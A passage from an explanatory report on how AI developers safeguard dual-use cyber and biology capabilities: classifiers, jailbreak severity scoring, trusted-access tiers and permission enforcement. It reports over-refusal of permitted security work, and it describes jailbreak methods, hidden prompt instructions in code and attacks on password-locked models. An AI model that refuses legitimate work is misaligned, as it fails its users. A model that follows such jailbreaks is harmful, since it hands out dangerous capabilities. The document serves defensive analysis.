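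The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic regarded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. One of them, from researchers at Amazon, had led to a brief suspension of the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags innocent requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

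The safety margin lowers the quality of users' results as well as blocking some of their requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, cites a footnote in Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.1, released that September. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points compared with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the new version ran on the fallback model. If so, the fallback model needs strong safeguards of its own.

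### The evidence at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic reported that, in early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That average includes the many people who never ask about security or biology, so a penetration tester could see far more fallbacks. It also combines the classifier's correct decisions with its mistakes, so it does not measure over-refusal.

Anthropic gathered several kinds of evidence on attacks:

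- In automated tests of hacking ability, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but these tests included no attempt to evade them.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none, with or without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.
- An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could restart or rewind when blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier generally available models. Some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.
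- An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.
- Outside red-teaming organisations found no universal jailbreak for long tasks carried out by agents, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, "made progress towards one" in a brief initial window.

The institute's result is brief but deserves weight because its testers are closer to the attackers who matter most. Developers can most easily prepare for public jailbreak techniques, and a bounty hunter may give up where a state agency would not. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

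That aim depends on noticing attacks that get through. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It also has the model assess each conversation after answering, a method that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. The model has already processed the conversation, so it needs only a short extra instruction to note the type of harm, the priority for human review and whether it refused. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

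These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which itself makes mistakes. A 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the method would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. This is tolerable if the flags are used only to prioritize conversations for review. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

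### Rewriting the biology classifier

Biology shows how far a developer can reduce over-refusal by improving the rules. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and so avoided a delay that it estimates at weeks or months.

Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research while letting more ordinary questions through.

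The resulting 85% cut covers all biology-related fallbacks, whether correct or mistaken, so it does not show exactly how far false positives fell. The remaining fallbacks include the virology that Anthropic means to block and some harmless questions still inside the margin.

Better rules cannot remove the rest, because legitimate biology often requires dangerous steps. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from studying the toxic parts of snake venom.

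### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, developers and governments need to agree on which ones are emergencies. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

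- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
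- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Since the levels rise by multiples, adding scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying risks. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

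Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been real and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain and rate zero on the scale, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

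This makes the scale a measure of added danger, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to intervene. A jailbreak can also become less severe on this scale without anyone fixing it, because rival models catch up. Developers have an interest in finding that their competitors' models could have done the same, so somebody other than the developer should check the capability score. A low score is also weak evidence of whether the same weakness in the classifier could expose something worse.

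### Results from later models

Anthropic relaxed one rule in Fable 5.1, allowing it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model's safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's.

OpenAI's models have had a more uneven record. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in spring 2026 and found a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks.

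For GPT-5.6, released that summer, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer partway through. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI then worked on the model's own refusals, and reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 91.5% refusal rate still leaves a good deal for the other layers to catch. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also runs classifiers, searches past conversations for abuse, and can ban an account that keeps trying.

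The improvement did not carry over smoothly to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

Independent testers found a related problem in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One test asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. An early version rarely refused with the classifiers off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

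The classifiers had therefore compensated for a failure in safety training, as layered safeguards are supposed to do. But a tester with access only to the finished product would have seen only refusals and missed the failure. To find such a gap, testers need access to each layer separately. OpenAI has given the UK institute this access to test its biological safeguards, including versions of the model without certain guardrails and the option to disable individual protections.

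### Coverage of every user

Trained refusals and classifiers work from a new account's first message, before the developer has any history to examine. They require no passport or employer's letter, so students and freelancers get the same treatment as staff at a large company. If someone steals a verified account, its record still describes the honest owner, but a classifier can react to the thief's requests.

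A user approved for one field is still subject to the classifiers for other fields. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher in that programme could ask Fable 5 about viral surface proteins, but a request for ransomware would still trigger the cyber classifier.

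## Verifying users and granting tiers of access

Before a developer can relax a classifier for some users, it needs evidence about them from outside the conversation. OpenAI began collecting such evidence in 2025, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran trusted access programmes for security work.

### OpenAI's path from ID checks to Daybreak

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" status for developers who wanted API access to its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that somebody from the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has since tightened that limit, and a person can now verify only one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

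These checks concerned who was behind an account, whatever its purpose. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot scheme for security work, built around the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that it wanted very few users to need to join the scheme and that it planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

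According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by April. It also added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first organisations to sign up, mostly large banks and security firms such as Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike.

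The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from 10 August. Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on defensive work. Red adds models trained for security, for users whose job includes writing exploits or attacking systems with permission. Blue is almost no help to a penetration tester who needs an exploit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red.

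The tiers still differ for newer models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires both Red and a further approval.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two programmes from spring 2026. Project Glasswing gave its Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted security teams fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a three-tier version of the second programme. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the change as a merger of the two.

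Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* gives the detailed rules. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, which Anthropic classes as "high-risk dual use" and blocks on Fable 5. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, because they protect their systems rather than attack them.

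Every tier includes the same models, but organisations in higher tiers may use them for more kinds of work. No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Some of these activities have legitimate uses. For example, a bank might want a tester to flood its website with traffic to see whether it stays up, but Anthropic does not offer anyone help with that.

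| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Blue: much the same defensive work |
| Upper tiers | Red Team Access: penetration testing and exploits, up to 75 users. Specialized Access: attacks on critical systems, up to 25 users | Red: advanced security testing and vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
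| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Models | The same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier | Red adds specialised models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones |
| Account security in the lower tier | Multi-factor login and API keys that last at most seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | A physical security key for individuals |
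| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate partner programme |
| Log retention | Compulsory, with exemptions for some organisations | Depends on separate data settings |
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None given |

### What each check establishes

Identity proofing ties an account to a real person. OpenAI asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie that matches its portrait. It refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Anthropic asks individuals for much the same. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI runs its checks through the company Persona and also looks at signals such as the health of the user's device. Allowing one account per person makes it harder for a banned user to return or for an attacker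 to spread a task over many accounts. But the check doesn't establish the person's job or intentions, and a criminal can get past it by paying someone else to show a passport.

An organisation also has to supply its legal name, address and any registration number. OpenAI may compare these with business or tax records, and may ask for proof that the applicant can act for the company. These checks should catch invented companies and employees who apply without authority, but they will not catch a real company founded for a bad purpose. That is presumably why Anthropic wants small testing firms without an accreditation to have been registered for at least a year.

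For Red Team Access, Anthropic then looks for evidence that attacking systems with permission is the applicant's normal work. A testing firm can show an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A company with its own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must show evidence of its security programme, name the team and its lead, and provide certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

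Checking a user's record of accredited work does more than the other checks to distinguish the bank's tester from a criminal with a valid passport, because such a record takes years to build. But a good record doesn't rule out future misuse. Criminals need the same skills that earn a certificate in exploit-writing, and a tester with an excellent record can still take a bribe.

Applicants must also describe what they will use the model for. On its own, this description is no more reliable than a claim typed into a chat, but the developer can compare later activity with it, and a false statement in a signed application is a breach of contract. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant under the old single-level scheme, Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the account's safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".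 Anthropic also requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It asks only for the confirmation, so it cannot tell whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack.

Verifying users does little to prevent misuse if somebody else can log in to an approved account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, which stores a secret that nobody can copy off the device. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key makes it much harder to steal a login with a fake website, but it cannot stop the owner from lending it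 to a friend, or malware from taking over once the owner has signed in. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protection.

Anthropic sets stricter requirements for higher tiers of access. Applicants for Red Team Access must have phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on every device. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own attestation for most of these requirements. It enforces the rules on API keys itself, by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

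Once an organisation has a grant, its administrators decide which employees can use it. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users include every administrator, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. For the upper two tiers, the organisation may add only people on the team it named in its application. Anthropic asks for identity details only for the applicant, so it relies largely on the employer's background checks for everyone else. At OpenAI's customers, administrators turn on Daybreak for chosen roles or projects, and users must then select it for their requests. Anthropic offers less control on its Team plan, where Defense Access covers every user, including those in sales.

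Monitoring can reveal work that doesn't match the application, such as a hospital's security team scanning a foreign power company. Like the application, though, it may not distinguish an authorised test from a break-in, because their logs can look the same.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Individuals who lose access to OpenAI's programme over account security have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and wait for OpenAI to decide whether to restore it. Neither company approves individual engagements, so the tester's employer is responsible for removing the tester from the programme when the bank's contract ends.

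### A penetration tester's application

Suppose the bank's tester works for a twelve-person consultancy that uses Claude through the API and wants to try Claude Mythos 5.2. The tester can't apply alone, because individuals get only Defense Access. The bank can't apply on the tester's behalf either, because Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply themselves.

An administrator at the consultancy applies for Red Team Access from the account the firm will use for the work, because approval does not cover its other accounts. The administrator verifies their identity, enters the firm's registration number and describes its services. The firm has no accreditation, so it sends proof that it registered more than a year ago, a link to its public list of services, certificates for two of its testers and a redacted statement of work from the past 12 months.

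Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower. If the consultancy already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. The tester can then use Mythos to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but not to develop exploits until Anthropic grants the higher tier.

Even Red Team Access covers only work on the consultancy's own systems. The bank is a customer, so the consultancy must also register a "managed service", explaining how the service runs and naming a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. The review takes about a week. The bank may receive finished reports that the consultancy's staff have checked, but it may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

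The administrator then creates a separate workspace, adds the tester, disables API keys and switches on Red Team Access. The tester opens that workspace and asks Claude for an exploit of a flaw in the bank's payment server, which it can now write. If the tester sent the same request from the firm's default workspace, Anthropic's classifiers would still apply in full. The whole process takes about three weeks if Anthropic meets its target times. Anthropic has not seen the bank's permission for this test, and at most has seen a redacted document from an earlier job.

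The consultancy would need OpenAI's Daybreak Red, but OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from extending their access to clients. Firms that want to use its models in managed services and customer engagements go through the partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

### Google's programme

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches.

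Google vets organisations more than individuals. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their own security, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell the model. Permitted dual-use work includes simulated attacks, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so independent researchers have no obvious way to apply.

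### Access for life scientists

The life-science programmes mostly vet institutions, because the legitimacy of an experiment depends largely on the institution that oversees it. Biology has no equivalent of the consent a bank can give to a test of its security.

Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation can get access to OpenAI's general models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and genomics. The research has to fit the institution's mission. OpenAI asks the organisation to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who watches for such misuse. The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and agrees to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if somebody uses the organisation's credentials to break the terms.

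These duties address a weakness in ID checks, because a colleague may notice a scientist's odd behaviour long before an AI company does. They don't help if the institution itself is the danger, as Biopreparat was.

OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. In April 2026 only approved business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, could use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide by June. University labs can apply through an academic plan, but only in the United States, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

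Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. The first participants had enrolled, but the program was not yet open to scientists in general. Anthropic also offered discounted accounts to verified heads of academic labs, but this verification did not authorise any dangerous work. Its *Expanding support for scientists* notes that those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

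### Enrolment, mistaken blocks and abuse

The companies have published little about how well these programmes work. When OpenAI cited "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams in April, it was describing an expansion under way, not counting members. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) put Project Glasswing at about 200 organisations in June. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many applicants it approves, how often it mistakenly blocks approved users in real work, or how many approved users it has caught abusing their access.

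Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether verification is strict enough. Anthropic describes stolen business credentials but does not give the number of cases or say whether any of the accounts belonged to approved security users.

There is slightly more evidence on mistaken blocks. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only specially approved users could get, completed just 57.3% of the advanced requests. Security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Its successor completed 95.0%, a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test, and models sometimes complete requests they should refuse. Anthropic gives no comparable figure and warns users in every tier to expect some refusals of permitted work.

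### Privacy and data retention

Verification requires applicants to hand over personal data. When OpenAI introduced its organisation checks in 2025, a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum, that biometric data could be sold if a contractor went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. That August another user wrote, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, that Persona had accepted their documents but OpenAI had still refused access. OpenAI says verification is only one part of eligibility, and it does not give details of individual decisions. Withholding those details may stop attackers from learning how to pass, but it also means that an honest applicant can submit a passport and a selfie and be refused without an explanation.

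Users can avoid this by not applying, but for some that meant going without access they previously had. In February 2026, developers whose accounts had been restricted by OpenAI's cyber safeguards could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access.

Data retention causes more trouble for businesses. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers at once. These contracts conflict with the 30-day retention that Anthropic requires for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits who can see the retained data. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

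Penetration testers have a particular reason to worry about this, because the logs may describe flaws that their clients have not yet fixed. Banks and law firms also have legal duties to control who sees their data.

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in response, after discussions with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the logs for signs of misuse or stolen credentials, but any alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find people to handle the alerts.

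This arrangement suits a large bank worried about a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is a weaker safeguard against a customer that misuses the model itself, because that customer would review the warnings about its own conduct. It does little for individuals, whose conversations Anthropic already retained under its consumer plans.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention, and organisations with that exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention. OpenAI treats data settings as separate from Daybreak approval, but organisations with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

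### Exclusion and delay

Trusted access programmes also give AI companies influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power in the industry. OpenAI had tried to address this concern in April, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising clear, objective criteria and more automation. Yet the factors it now lists for Daybreak include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

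Both schemes confine independent researchers to the lower tier. This is partly justified, because an employer can run background checks, manage devices and dismiss someone who misuses the model, while a person working alone has nobody to do these things. But the rule also keeps skilled people with long public records out of the higher tier. A freelance tester could form a company, but Anthropic's route for small firms without an accreditation requires two certified testers. The company could avoid that requirement with a recent CVE credit in its name, if Anthropic accepted it.

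Restrictions based on location are harder to get around. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it cannot approve people in places that its identity checks do not cover. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it offered the model only to some US organisations, while working with the US government on wider access. A hospital in an unsupported country may face the same attackers as a US hospital, but it lacks the same access.

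Some of the credentials on Anthropic's list are national. CHECK is a British government scheme and FedRAMP an American one, so a testing firm in Nairobi is unlikely to have either. The list also includes more widely available alternatives, such as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for companies with their own red teams. A CVE credit may be the fairest, since a researcher anywhere can earn one by finding and reporting a flaw.

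Anthropic's other response is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct prompting carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. If a product returns only a suggested patch or a security alert, the user cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into its own code scanner and began working with security firms to build it into theirs. This could help a small hospital that wants its software fixed, but not a penetration tester who needs the exploit itself.

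More precise classifiers reduce the number of people who need to apply. Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Penetration testers and exploit writers gain least from the change, because Anthropic still diverts their work to a weaker model.

For those who have to apply, the wait matters most in an emergency. If Anthropic meets its target, a company that discovers a break-in on Monday would get Defense Access by Wednesday, when the attackers may have finished. If the company uses Mythos through a cloud provider, access starts about five business days after approval. It makes sense to enrol before anything goes wrong, but this is easier for a company with a full-time security team than for a volunteer who maintains open-source software at weekends.

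## Ways to enforce different permissions on one model

When Anthropic or OpenAI approves the bank's penetration tester, it records the approval in a database, but it still has to make its service behave differently for that account. It can change the classifiers around the model, switch the account to another model, or offer the model only through a product with one narrow purpose. Researchers are also trying to build the restrictions into the model's weights.

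### The same weights behind different classifiers

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so granting access changes only which requests the classifiers block. The tester's request for an exploit falls back to a weaker model if it comes from an ordinary account, but Mythos answers it if it comes from a workspace with Red Team Access.

This design costs little because Anthropic trains one model and can grant new permissions without further training. At launch, both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The design also saves some testing. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for behaviour such as deception and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same.

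The drawback is that only a classifier separates Fable users from the full model. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where the classifiers don't intervene. An unapproved user who gets past the classifier could therefore obtain much the same exploit as the tester, though the jailbreak itself may reduce its quality. Stricter identity checks would not help, because this user never applied for access.

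### A separately trained model

OpenAI's Cyber models, such as gpt-5.6-cyber, are separate from its general models. Users approved for the early GPT-5.4-Cyber got a model that refused fewer requests, as well as looser filters. Users cannot get a Cyber model by prompting a general one, because OpenAI's servers check that their organisation is approved before running a Cyber model. OpenAI tells users of its programming tool that selecting a model does not grant access to it.

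An attacker can still try to jailbreak the general model. If the two models differ mainly in which requests they refuse, the general model may contain nearly as much knowledge about exploits as the other, and only its trained refusals and the classifiers stop an attacker from getting it.

A second model also costs more, because OpenAI has to train, test, serve and eventually retire it. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027, and customers who built tools on that model have to move to a newer one before then. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added a network check that accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Someone who stole a customer's API key would also need to send requests through that customer's network.

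### A setting on each request

OpenAI can also relax the safeguards on a general model for individual requests. In its Responses API, the customer's software sets the field access_programs.cyber to daybreak_blue or daybreak_red.

Suppose the bank has Daybreak Red and one of its own security staff wants GPT-6.1 Terra, a general model, to write the exploit. An outside tester would need OpenAI's partner programme. An owner of the bank's API organisation first switches on Red for a named project other than the default one. Someone who owns only the project cannot do this. The change can take 15 minutes. The employee's software then sends the request with that project's key and the field set to daybreak_red. If the software leaves the field out or uses OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, Terra applies its standard safeguards, even though the bank, the project and the employee are the same.

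Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this arrangement for computer systems in general and called it "fail-safe defaults". A program gets no access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. If the employee forgets the field, the model will probably refuse a request it should have answered, which is annoying but safe. The bank's customer-service chatbot runs in another project, so it never gets the looser safeguards.

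The field is sent separately from the prompt, so typing "daybreak_red" into a message has no effect. But anyone with the enabled project's key can add the field. If the bank built an internal chatbot that always sent the field, every employee who used the chatbot would get the permission.

This method presumably takes OpenAI little work. Most of the effort is configuration, which customers do. OpenAI's troubleshooting page lists many possible mistakes, including using the wrong organisation, a key from another project or an outdated app. An ordinary answer from Terra doesn't confirm that the setting is on. GPT-6 Sol needs the Blue setting even if the organisation has Red.

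### A product that returns only the result

Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, has run Mythos 5 in the background since August 2026. A customer selects a code repository, and the scanner returns a list of flaws. Each entry includes a standard weakness category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A human must approve the fix before anyone applies it.

If the tester had the source code of the bank's payment server, the scanner might find the flaw and propose a patch, but it gives the tester no way to request an exploit. The tester could open Claude Code to work on the patch, but Anthropic runs that session on the models the organisation already has access to, so the usual classifiers would still apply to a request for an exploit unless Anthropic granted further permission.

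Removing the prompt doesn't rule out a jailbreak, because the model still reads the customer's code, and someone could hide instructions in a comment. The fixed output format should limit what an attacker could extract this way. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its intended task, but gives no details.

A harder problem is that a correct report of an unpatched flaw also helps attackers. Anthropic intends the scanner for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source software into their own repository.

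Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary usage, with no extra fee. The main drawback is that somebody has to build a product for each task, so a defender with an unusual problem may find that no product covers it.

### Passwords and roles in the prompt

Having the model itself check a credential would be simpler. A password-locked model is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 to study whether testers can uncover hidden abilities, and found that they could. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, note that further training on a small number of demonstrations restored the locked abilities.

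Customers of a closed model usually can't retrain it like that, but they may be able to get past a password lock with prompts alone. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) took models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and locked skills such as solving maths problems and writing database queries behind a password. Their strongest automated attack got past the lock in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the skill. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* adds that near-spellings of the password can also open such a lock.

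Locket, an alternative from He and colleagues, uses no password. The service identifies the customer at login, and an access control module outside the model attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each skill the customer may not use. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for that skill. The same attacks succeeded against Locket at most 5% of the time. Attaching an adapter took about a second, and each one added less than 2% to the model's parameters.

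This comparison overstates the benefit of moving the check outside the model because He et al. trained the adapters, but not the password lock, to withstand attacks. They also counted any answer without a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a successful attack, regardless of its quality. The adapters leave the skill in the weights, so stronger jailbreaks might still elicit it.

A developer could also tell the model the rule instead of giving it special training. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret, a password and an instruction to reveal the secret only to users who supplied the password. Across 500 scenarios, some models revealed the secret to users without the password, and some refused users who had it. GPT-4o never leaked the secret, but it refused about a sixth of the users who gave the right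 password. Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld the secret from users who asked plainly without the password, but did so only 40% of the time when they added a standard jailbreak text that presented the conversation as fictional and denied that any password rule existed. OpenAI's o3 never revealed the secret in response to this jailbreak, and newer models may also resist it.

Other researchers have trained models to follow the permissions of a user's role, such as manager or accountant. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), adding jailbreak examples to the training data raised a small model's accuracy under prompt injection from 70% to 87%. The remaining 13% error rate is still too high for reliable access control. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested models that write database queries for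 users with different permissions. Checking each query against the policy in a separate step let fewer forbidden queries through. Fine-tuning the model on the permissions gave a better balance between safety and usefulness, so a separate check has drawbacks too.

A password typed into a prompt is weak access control because the model processes it together with the user's pleas, stories and false claims, any of which can change its answer. An ordinary login system compares the password with its record and ignores everything else the user writes. A shared password also doesn't show who typed it. If the developer trained the password into the weights, withdrawing it from one person means retraining the model and giving everyone else a new password.

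### Checking permission outside the model

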